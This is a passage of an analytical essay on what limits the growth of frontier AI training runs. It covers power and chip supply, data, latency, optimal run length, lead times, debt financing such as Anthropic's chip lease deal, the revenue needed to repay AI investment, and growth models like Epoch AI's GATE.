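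The cost of generating electricity is not the main obstacle. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that a developer who had to build gas plants with carbon capture to power its own H100s would pay up to $4,000 per chip for the plants and $2,000 for the electricity. That would add 20% to the $30,000 price of a chip. Epoch expected the added cost to reach 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient. In its more recent figures, the two improve at about the same rate, so the added cost may stay closer to 20%.

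The delays are harder to avoid. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a new plant in the United States waits about five years on average for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten. Generators also need step-up transformers to raise their voltage to that of the grid. In 2024, Epoch AI put the delivery time for transformers at up to two years. By August 2026, step-up transformers took over three years on average, according to Business Report, and developers of some 600 GW of proposed American data centres were still looking for power. Many of those projects will never be built, so the figure overstates real demand. EPRI says the grid can support the growth but that timing is a major challenge. Many developers now build their own power supply on site to avoid the wait.

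### Chips

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that keeps the processor supplied with data. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors and joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. A shortage of any component limits how many chips can be finished.

In 2024 Epoch AI expected the number of chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each new chip to be 44% faster than the previous year's. It estimated that by 2030 about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) could be available for one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need only about 20 million. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's chips, that run would be possible once the world had about 100 million.

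Production has grown quickly enough to pass that total early. Epoch AI has measured 2.5-fold yearly growth in new capacity since 2024, which is in the upper half of the range it had assumed. Growth was much faster in 2023, when new capacity rose sixfold as Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is higher partly because it includes that surge.

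Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia was between two generations of chips during the latest quarters. Shipment data for Google's chips suggest the opposite. Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled its shipments of computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Buyers will probably have acquired about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in 2027. But if one training run can use at most 5% to 6% of the world's chips, the more realistic maximum from the previous section, a run on 20 million chips requires about 360 million worldwide. The same growth rate would produce that many by early 2029.

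Chip production can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for much longer without enormous spending. Even if compute per dollar improves by 45% a year, spending would have to rise by a factor of 1.7 a year. AI investment would grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to about $5 trillion in 2029 and $9 trillion in 2030, when it would equal 6% of world output.

In the short term, memory is the scarcest component. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. A Micron executive called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. The four leading American chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory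 accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

Those four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. They can get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. They already use nearly all the memory and packaging, so more supply has to come from new production lines. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's expansion, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, but this would provide more memory only after the new lines are running.

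### Data

A developer that trains on more text also wants a larger model. With DeepMind's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the standard formula for training compute becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The 2024 analysis estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, about 30 times more than the largest known training sets. By the formula, training a model once on all of it would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Coincidentally, 1% of world output would buy almost exactly that much compute at New Carlisle's price.

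The true limit could be far from this figure. Developers discard most web text as low-quality, but they can also train on the same text several times. Pictures and video might add as much again. Epoch AI assumed about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, with each image or second equivalent to 22 tokens, or roughly 400 trillion tokens in total. Nobody knows how much training on them would help a model reason or write. Including all the uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated a range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, which is why its data limit spans more than three orders of magnitude.

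Developers can also generate text with an existing model, though Epoch AI left this out of its estimate to be cautious. It calculated that producing high-quality text for a new model might take about as much compute as training the model, so a run would need twice the compute for the same result, or a sixth of a step. The approach works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and it may fail where checking is unreliable. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 has made the shortage of text less important, because the model learns from its own attempts. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop a run that a developer can otherwise afford, but it could make the compute less useful.

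### Latency

Even with unlimited chips, some steps of training have to happen one after another. For each batch of data, the computers work through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and they must finish before they can adjust the parameters and start the next batch. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain size, each update improves the model little more than one from a smaller batch would.

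Epoch AI calculated that the largest model anyone could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. It assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured figure for GPT-4, and at least 120 microseconds per layer for each batch. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would need 233 million batches, which leaves a tenth of a second for each, enough for about 840 layers (GPT-3 had 96). If signals also have to travel between servers, the delay per layer rises to about 400 microseconds and the limit falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

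The low end of Epoch AI's range for the latency limit, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is about 40 times the compute that 1% of world output would buy at 2026 prices, so latency would matter only with much larger budgets or much cheaper chips.

### How long a run can usefully last

A developer short of chips could train for longer, but this stops paying off within about a year. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explained why. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date and has to choose when to start. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computing, but it also commits the whole run to older chips and older methods. At some point the loss outweighs the gain. If hardware improves by a factor *h* each year and algorithms by a factor *a*, the best length is:

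length in years = 1 ÷ (ln *h* + ln *a*)

"The Longest Training Run" concluded that training runs were unlikely to last longer than 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later updated its estimates of annual progress to 1.35x for hardware and 3x for algorithms, which gives a maximum of 8.6 months, with an interval from 6 to 14. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the maximum further.

A training run slightly shorter or longer than the ideal length loses little effective compute. With the updated inputs, a one-year run achieves 94% of the ideal run's effective compute, a 100-day run about 70%, and a two-year run less than half.

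*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post, argues that two of the model's assumptions are false and that data on past runs don't support its account of how researchers choose a run's length. The same data are consistent with all but the shortest version of the upper limit. Developers can also add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for waiting. The formula is still useful as a rough maximum. Companies have another reason to keep runs short, because they compete to release models every few months.

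The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend they reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from 2025 to 2029. After that, any growth in training compute has to come from hardware and utilisation. Without longer runs, compute would grow 3.4-fold a year instead of the historical 4.8-fold, and a step the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 3.4 years instead of 2.7. Epoch AI attributes a larger part of past growth, about a third, to longer runs, which would leave 2.8-fold growth a year and make a step take four years.

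The largest training runs have hardly lengthened. Astra reportedly trained for 90 to 120 days, and GPT-4 for 90 to 100. OpenAI could therefore still use 2.5 times as much compute by training for 8.6 months, but this would be a one-time gain of 0.2 steps.

### Why larger projects take longer

Larger budgets also buy things that take longer to make. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds roughly a year of lead time, the time between planning a project and using the result:

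| Investment in compute by one developer | What takes the time | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 |

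The delay matters because investors will probably pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. The longer each stage takes to build, the longer they wait for that evidence. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would bring it to $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to push that back to around 2035.

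The size of this delay is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so if each added one year, the total delay would be less than two years. Epoch AI gets about five years because it assumes that delays accumulate from one stage to the next. Developers can also start work on permits before they have the money. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, though a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

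The slowdown has not appeared so far. According to Epoch AI's later figures, compute spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic is growing faster than the 2.2-fold a year in the 2025 argument. This is partly because they rent capacity that other companies have already built, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Renting lets a developer avoid the construction delay, but the industry as a whole still faces it, and renting stops working once the leading developers use most of the world's chips.

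### Which limits come before 1% of world output

Power becomes a limit first. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training run in 2030 to use 4 to 16 GW. At $32 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt for a large site, the cluster would cost roughly $130 billion to $610 billion, or 0.1% to 0.5% of world output in 2026. Better chips won't change these shares much if the power needed per dollar of chips stays roughly constant, as it has recently.

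A run like today's (100 days in 16-bit arithmetic), but with four years of efficiency gains, would perform about 3 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 4 to 16 GW of power. That is 0.8 to 1.1 steps beyond Astra. Training for 216 days in 8-bit arithmetic would add about a third of a step.

A cluster costing 1% of world output would use more than a third of the 100 GW that all AI might use in 2030. At 2026 prices, it would contain 26 million to 52 million H100-equivalents, between half and all of the chips that buyers will have acquired by the end of 2026. If the cluster took a fifth of the industry's investment for two years, the industry would have to invest $3.2 trillion a year, more than three times what it invests now.

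Given three to five years, money can relieve most of the shortage of power and chips. American companies added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010, and Epoch AI thinks suppliers could add 100 GW if they planned it three to five years ahead. Chip makers can add memory and packaging lines in about two years and new factories in four to five. Money helps less with transmission lines and local opposition, though developers can avoid some of these problems by generating power on site, and it cannot make very long training runs worthwhile.

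If the power available to the largest run keeps growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year after 2030, it will reach 34 to 40 GW between 2031 and 2033. Cost trends alone had suggested that a cluster costing 1% of output would arrive in 2030 or 2031. The later dates also assume that someone orders the equipment early enough. To have that much power in 2032, a developer and its suppliers would need to commit the money between 2027 and 2029, when the largest runs will still cost a small fraction of that amount.

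## Whether investors can finance larger runs and earn the money back

In 2026 the five American companies that own the largest clouds will, for the first time, invest more than their businesses bring in. Lenders have been willing to cover the difference and would probably finance clusters several times the size of the one that trained GPT-6 Astra. A full step beyond Astra would be harder to finance, because the cluster would cost $400 billion to $840 billion at 2026 prices. It would have to support sales of roughly $200 billion to $400 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. If investors don't expect that revenue, they will stop funding larger clusters long before spending reaches 1% of world output.

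### From cash flow to debt

Operating cash flow is the money that a company's ordinary business brings in during a year, before it invests any of it. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle used to pay for their data centres out of this money and had plenty left over. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, compared their cash flow with their capital expenditure. The table uses his figures as The Irish Times gives them, with cash flow worked out from the surplus or shortfall in each year:

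| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $97 billion | $416 billion | $801 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $252 billion | $603 billion | $708 billion |
| Expenditure as a share of cash flow | 38% | 69% | 113% |

Oracle plans to spend 138% more than its cash flow and Amazon 36% more. Meta's spending roughly equals its cash flow, and Alphabet and Microsoft will still spend slightly less than theirs.

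The combined shortfall of $93 billion is only 12% of planned spending, and companies this profitable can easily borrow that much. But their cash flow is growing by about 17% in 2026 while their spending nearly doubles. If spending grew by 50% in 2027 and cash flow by another 17%, the shortfall would quadruple to about $370 billion.

The Bank for International Settlements' January 2026 bulletin, *Financing the AI boom*, predicted a shift from cash flow to debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit. Private credit means loans from investment funds rather than banks, on terms that outsiders rarely see. Morgan Stanley projects nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, about half of it financed with outside money, according to Fortune's *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026). An earlier draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper gives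 Morgan Stanley's breakdown of the debt: about $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate bonds and $150 billion of securities backed by payments from data centres.

Companies can also rent data centres that others have borrowed money to build. The best-known example is Hyperion, a 2 GW site that will cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, and their joint company borrowed another $27 billion. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under five successive four-year leases. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed amount, Meta has to pay the difference.

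The joint company pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on its own bonds. The extra interest adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, neither the future rent nor the guarantee counts as debt in Meta's accounts yet. The rating agency Moody's found that the large cloud companies had promised about $970 billion in lease payments, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets.

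Hyperion's price of $15 billion per gigawatt is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power supply alone, so Meta probably still has to pay for the chips. Lenders will put up 90% of the cost of a building because Meta has promised to pay for it and it lasts for decades, whereas chips lose their value much faster.

Borrowers without a company like Meta behind them pay more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took in $2.6 billion in a recent quarter, lost $49 million before interest and paid $640 million in interest, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (2026). It pays about 9% interest on its newest debt. In late July, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a roughly 50% chance of default within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. Such prices overstate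 the danger somewhat, since sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk. Even so, some lenders clearly doubt that every company in the boom will survive.

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

AI developers are weaker borrowers than the cloud companies because they have shorter histories and less dependable cash flow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is a case study of how Anthropic obtained the use of nearly $50 billion of borrowed money anyway. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure.

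Most of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company created for this one deal borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips and profits from each one, has promised to cover most of the investors' losses in that case, up to a reported $29 billion. The investors lent in three parts:

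| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 point | Broadcom's guarantee, repaid early |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom's guarantee, repaid early |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No guarantee, repaid last |

Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment behind it.

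The buildings have separate loans. At five sites, project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. A company called Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this guarantee, the debt at one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI attributes this partly to possible construction delays and to the limits of the guarantee.

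Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The strongest evidence is that investors agreed to much of this lending before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. If the lease has to repay all $34.5 billion over five years at about 6%, Anthropic owes about $8 billion a year for the chips alone. That was nearly all of its annualised revenue when it announced the plan, and about a sixth of its annualised revenue by May 2026.

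The case is weaker evidence that investors would lend larger sums. Broadcom or Google guarantees 91% of the debt, all but $4.5 billion, so the case mostly shows that investors will lend against the promises of two large, profitable companies. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of chips through 2028. On the same terms, this could require close to $700 billion of debt and $600 billion of guarantees, and lenders would have to judge whether the guarantors could pay.

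The guarantees might also be worth little when they are needed, because a slump in AI demand deep enough to stop Anthropic's payments would probably also cut Broadcom's sales and lower the resale value of the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh worries about links of this kind across the industry. In a briefing covered in CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, he compared the opacity of these special-purpose companies to that of the American mortgage market before 2007, though he doesn't think a crisis is imminent.

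Anthropic is also an unusually favourable case, since few companies have ever grown so fast. $50 billion is about 0.04% of world output, so a cluster costing 1% of output would need 26 times as much. The case study is good evidence that lenders will finance the next few doublings of Astra's cluster, but it provides little evidence about whether they would finance a trillion-dollar one.

### How much revenue the investment needs

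Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 GW of American data centre capacity to be ready by 2032. At his price of $41 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $7.5 trillion, and work on later projects brings the total for 2025 to 2032 to $10.3 trillion. CNA reports that the industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return. EconoTimes reports another version of the estimate, with 188 GW of capacity, nearly $9 trillion of investment and a need for $3.55 trillion in revenue at maturity. Both revenue figures are more than 2% of the world output that the IMF projects for 2031.

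A simple calculation explains a large part of this. Computing equipment makes up about $28 billion of the cost of a gigawatt, and the building and power supply make up the other $13 billion. The cloud companies assume that servers last five to six years, an assumption that Kshirsagar (2026), in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*, calls questionable. Suppose that the equipment lasts five years, the building lasts twenty, and investors want 10% a year. The owner has to collect enough each year to repay the price and the return before the asset becomes worthless:

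yearly payment = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Here *r* is the required return and *n* is the life in years. The payment comes to 26.4% of the price for the equipment and 11.7% for the building:

$28 billion × 26.4% + $13 billion × 11.7% ≈ $8.9 billion per gigawatt per year

For 183 GW that is $1.6 trillion a year. The $3.7 trillion is $20 billion per gigawatt, a little over twice as much. Electricity explains little of the gap, at about $0.7 billion per gigawatt if it costs $75 per megawatt-hour. But revenue also has to cover staff, sales, taxes and the profits of every company between the chip and the customer, so hardware plausibly accounts for only about half of it.

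Anthropic's finances seem similar. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If the revenue reported for July is right, the company was taking in about $16 billion a quarter, so it spent about 60% of its revenue on compute.

The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions:

| Life of the computing equipment | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
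|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.1 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 5 years | $1.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 6 years | $1.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

*Yearly payment needed on 183 GW, before other costs*

How long the chips stay useful matters more than the return investors require. At a 10% return, the payment needed to recover the investment rises by 60% if the chips last three years instead of six. With a five-year life, tripling the return from 5% to 15% raises the payment by less than 40%. Rapid improvement in chips makes training cheaper, but it can also shorten the time that owners of older chips have to earn their money back.

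Kshirsagar points out that customers must also pay the $3.7 trillion out of either extra output or money that employers now spend on wages. In the most cautious of three scenarios he takes from the Anthropic Institute, AI adds $540 billion to US output in 2030, far less than the revenue needed two years later. American data centres also serve customers abroad, however, so some of that revenue could come from outside the US.

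### How fast revenue is growing

Published revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic vary in quality. All of these are annualised:

| Date | Company | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion | Statement by its finance chief |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | About $9 billion | Epoch AI's case study |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Over $25 billion | Epoch AI's case study |
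| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over $47 billion | Epoch AI's case study |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | Reuters, from one unnamed source |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Near $70 billion | Axios, from unnamed sources |

The last OpenAI figure is uncertain, because six weeks earlier the press had put the company's revenue at just over $40 billion. Depending on which OpenAI figure is used, the companies' combined revenue was running at $105 billion to $135 billion a year, up from about $30 billion at the end of 2025.

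Van Nieuwerburgh, as quoted by CNA, starts from industry revenue of about $100 billion, which would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to reach $3.7 trillion in 2032. Starting from $135 billion, it would have to grow by 74% a year. Revenue has grown several times faster than that in 2026, but such growth would be difficult to sustain for six years, because in the last year the industry would have to add more than $1.6 trillion of sales.

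This comparison is somewhat unfair to the industry. The $3.7 trillion is for all American AI capacity, while the $100 billion leaves out what Google and Meta earn from AI in search and advertising, and everything that smaller developers sell. Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue would overstate the total, since much of it is money that OpenAI and Anthropic pay them.

Optimistic forecasts from 2025 have held up well so far. OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to earn $20 billion that year, and *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argued that annualised revenue of more than $400 billion was plausible by the end of the decade. A year later, the two companies were between a quarter and a third of the way to $400 billion.

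Another approach infers the expected returns from the spending itself. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) asked what companies must believe for their investment to make sense, and arrived at scenarios in which AI makes up 8% to 39% of the economy by 2030. These scenarios indicate how large companies expect AI to become, but they aren't evidence that the companies are right, because the method assumes that they invest sensibly.

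### What a buyer gets from another seventyfold increase

Revenue growth shows that customers want AI. Whether they would pay for a model from a much larger training run is a narrower question, and scaling laws give a discouraging first answer. OpenAI's original scaling study, from 2020, found that a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05. One step then multiplies the error by:

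67^−0.05 ≈ 0.81

A developer that pays for 67 times as much compute reduces its model's error by 19%. DeepMind's later fit of error against compute, which underlies its Chinchilla model, excludes the error that no model could remove. Under that fit, the same increase in compute removes about half of the remaining error.

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord used the 2020 exponent to argue that scaling is a remarkably inefficient way to improve accuracy. Halving the error takes about a million times as much compute, or 3.3 steps. At 2026 prices, a run a million times the size of Astra's would cost $450 trillion to $900 trillion on an amortised basis, or 3.5 to 7 times world output.

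But customers pay for finished work rather than lower prediction error, and the value of finished work can rise much faster than accuracy. If a task has 100 stages that must all go right, a model that gets 99% of stages right finishes the task 37% of the time. With 19% fewer mistakes it finishes 44% of the time, and with half as many, 61%. Halving the mistakes could decide whether the model is worth using for a company that has to check for failures and redo them. This only illustrates how a small gain might become valuable, because the link between prediction error and mistakes at work is loose. For example, reinforcement learning raised OpenAI's capability scores more than twice as much as the larger pretraining run for GPT-4.5 did, with almost no change in prediction error.

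The economist Servaas Storm went further than Ord, arguing in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) that language models had already peaked, that the returns to more chips and data centres were diminishing quickly, and that the investment boom was a bubble about to burst. His claim about a peak now looks wrong. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, about as fast as in the year before, and the two leading developers' revenue more than tripled in 2026. He may still be right about a bubble, because an industry can grow quickly without earning enough to repay what it borrowed. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which is too early to check.

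Growth in revenue and capability shows that spending on AI has paid off in better products, but not that the largest runs were responsible. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest, although most of its 2026 models took less than five times GPT-4's compute, if the company's statement is right. An investor could reasonably conclude that additional money should go into experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers, in which case AI investment would keep growing but the largest run would not. However, OpenAI chose to make Astra its largest run ever, and Anthropic's statement may not cover its biggest models.

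It's possible to estimate what a developer would have to earn to justify one more step. Astra's cluster cost $6 billion to $12.5 billion, so a cluster 67 times as large would cost $400 billion to $840 billion at the same prices. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply about 49 cents of revenue a year for each dollar of hardware and buildings, or $200 billion to $410 billion. But developers need compute for much more than their largest run, and all of it has to pay for itself:

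| Share of the developer's compute in the run | Revenue needed per year, 2026 prices | After four years of cheaper compute |
|---|---|---|
| 14%, as with Astra | $1.4 trillion to $3 trillion | $390 billion to $820 billion |
| 50% | $400 billion to $830 billion | $110 billion to $230 billion |

The last column uses the 3.6-fold improvement for a whole cluster, including its building. A developer that waits for this improvement and concentrates its compute could justify another step with revenue two to three times what OpenAI or Anthropic reportedly earns now. That seems achievable by about 2030. A developer that kept Astra's proportions would need several hundred billion dollars a year in revenue, which is possible only if the present boom lasts for some years. A second step would again require 67 times as much compute, and it is hard to see who would pay for it unless AI greatly enlarges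 the economy.

### If spending slows

Many analysts expect the growth in investment to slow soon. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo told clients that most investors now think AI capital expenditure will "slow meaningfully in 2028", according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*. Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics expect the cloud companies' spending to grow more slowly from 2027 because of shortages and higher borrowing costs. In a baseline projection by Goldman Sachs, AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or only 16% a year. The projection starts below the bank's $1 trillion estimate for 2026 because it is based on expected chip sales, and it isn't a forecast of demand.

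Slower growth would make each step take much longer. Since GPT-4, the compute in the largest runs has grown about threefold a year, and at that rate a step takes 3.8 years. If spending grew 16% a year and compute per dollar improved 45% a year, purchases of new compute would grow 1.7-fold a year. A step would then take about eight years if the largest run kept a constant share of those purchases. If spending didn't grow, it would take eleven. Developers could delay the slowdown for a few years by putting more of their compute into one run.

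Even a crash that halved investment in 2027 would do little damage at first. Companies would still add about 23 million H100-equivalents to the 52 million that buyers will have by the end of 2026, so the world's stock would grow by 45% instead of 150%, a difference of an eighth of a step. The length of the slump matters most for training compute.

In a slump, the largest training runs could shrink or grow. A developer short of cash would probably cut research first, including its largest run, because its lease payments are fixed and serving customers brings in money. But failing companies would also have to sell or rent out their chips cheaply, so a developer with cash to spare, such as Google, could train a larger model for the same money. It would have only a few years to use those chips before they went out of date.

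The timing of the slowdown could matter more than its depth. A cluster costing 1% of world output needs power equipment and chip factories that take suppliers several years to deliver. If investors lose confidence in 2028, companies will place those orders late, and suppliers will still need several years to fill them after the money returns.

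## Whether AI-driven growth would raise the ceiling

The ceilings discussed so far are fixed shares of a world economy growing at about its usual pace. AI could raise them by making output grow faster, so that the same share pays for more compute each year. It could also raise them if investors or governments expected gains so large that they put a much larger share of output into AI. A larger share would matter far more than faster growth. If world output grew by 30% a year instead of 3%, a developer limited to spending 1% of output could keep training compute growing fourfold a year for only a little over a year longer.

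### Faster growth under a fixed share

Take a developer that starts with a $35 billion cluster like New Carlisle and stops when its largest cluster costs 1% of world output, about 37 times as much. If compute per dollar improves by 49% a year after inflation, fourfold growth in compute requires spending to grow by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7-fold a year. If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, the earlier formula for the time to reach a ceiling becomes:

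years to the ceiling = ln 37 ÷ ln(2.7 ÷ (1 + *g*))

| Yearly growth of world output | Years to a 1% ceiling | Extra years from growth | Years to a 10% ceiling | Years per step once at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| 3% | 3.8 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 6.4 |

Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented for the world economy, but spending that rises 2.7-fold a year would still far exceed it. Output would also have to grow 2.7-fold a year for the cluster's share to stay constant. Raising the ceiling from 1% to 10% of output adds 2.4 years at ordinary 3% growth, about twice what raising growth from 3% to 30% adds under a 1% ceiling. Faster growth helps more in the long run, because a developer at the ceiling could take another step in 6.4 years instead of 9.8.

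The table also overstates the effect of AI-driven growth by assuming that it starts immediately, when nobody knows whether it will come. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over a decade run from 0.1% to 30%. In simulations by the research organisation RAND, economies that embrace AI agents grow 3.8 percentage points faster each year until 2045 than economies that limit AI to being a tool. An extra 3.8 points on top of 3% growth would delay reaching the 1% ceiling by about two months.

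### The argument from labour income

The case for spending a much larger share of world output on training compute starts with what the world pays its workers, which Epoch AI put at about $60 trillion a year in 2024. If AI could do their work, capturing even a small part of that sum would justify investing trillions of dollars, before counting any effect on growth. Full automation might also speed up growth tenfold or more, so reaching it a few years earlier could be worth a substantial part of world output.

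To sustain the present investment of a trillion dollars a year, AI would have to earn about $3.3 trillion a year, or 5% of world pay. To sustain investment of 10% of world output, it would have to earn about $41 trillion a year, more than two-thirds of world pay. These estimates use the cost figures in the previous section, which imply that a gigawatt of AI capacity has to bring in about $20 billion a year. Replacing its computing equipment every five years and its buildings every twenty costs about $6 billion a year, so each dollar of steady investment needs a little over three dollars of revenue.

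The argument easily supports spending at today's level if AI takes over a modest amount of work. It supports a share of world output ten times larger only if AI can substitute for workers widely and soon. The substitution must be widespread because, to earn $41 trillion of revenue, AI would have to replace more than $41 trillion of wages. Employers won't switch unless AI is cheaper than their staff, and competition between developers would pass much of the saving on to customers. The substitution must also come soon because chips bought today will be obsolete in about five years. An investor who expects widespread automation in 2040 has good reason to fund research now, but should buy most of the chips later.

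Epoch AI presented the premise as conditional and suggested that investors might be persuaded of it if, for example, a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's revenue has since passed that level. This is good evidence that customers will pay for AI, but $20 billion is only 0.03% of what workers worldwide are paid, and much of the revenue comes from people who use AI to help with their own work.

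### Why one large run can serve a whole economy

A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for, so it can justify spending far more on training the model than anyone would spend on training an employee, who can't be copied. Epoch AI argued that this difference gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles what AI produces.

The argument relies on a trade-off between training and running a model. A developer can often get the same performance from a smaller training run if the model does more work on each task, for example by producing several answers and picking the best. If *T* is training compute, *I* is the compute for running copies, and each tenfold cut in *T* takes 10ᶜ times as much *I* to make up, then:

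output ∝ *I* × *T*ᶜ

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* = 1, doubling only the compute used to run the AI doubles output, because there are twice as many copies. Doubling the training compute as well makes each copy twice as productive, so output rises fourfold. At this value of *c*, the formula also implies that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the most output by using half of it for training. Very large training runs would therefore be worth paying for if AI took over a large part of the economy.

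If AI systems could also make chips, the extra output could go into more chips, which would increase output again. In Epoch AI's toy model of such an economy, growth speeds up without limit, but the model assumes that chips never wear out and that the economy produces nothing else. The real trade-off holds over only a few factors of ten. Beyond some amount of training, a model gets no better at a given task, and the returns stop increasing. Prices would also fall, because four times as much computer code isn't worth four times as much if companies have already bought the most useful programs.

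### How the GATE model works

Epoch AI combined these ideas in the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025). It simulates a world economy in which a single imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, AI chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over many decades, counting later consumption for less.

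Each year of the simulation goes through the same loop:

1. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute. Better software improves every chip in use, while better hardware only improves new ones.
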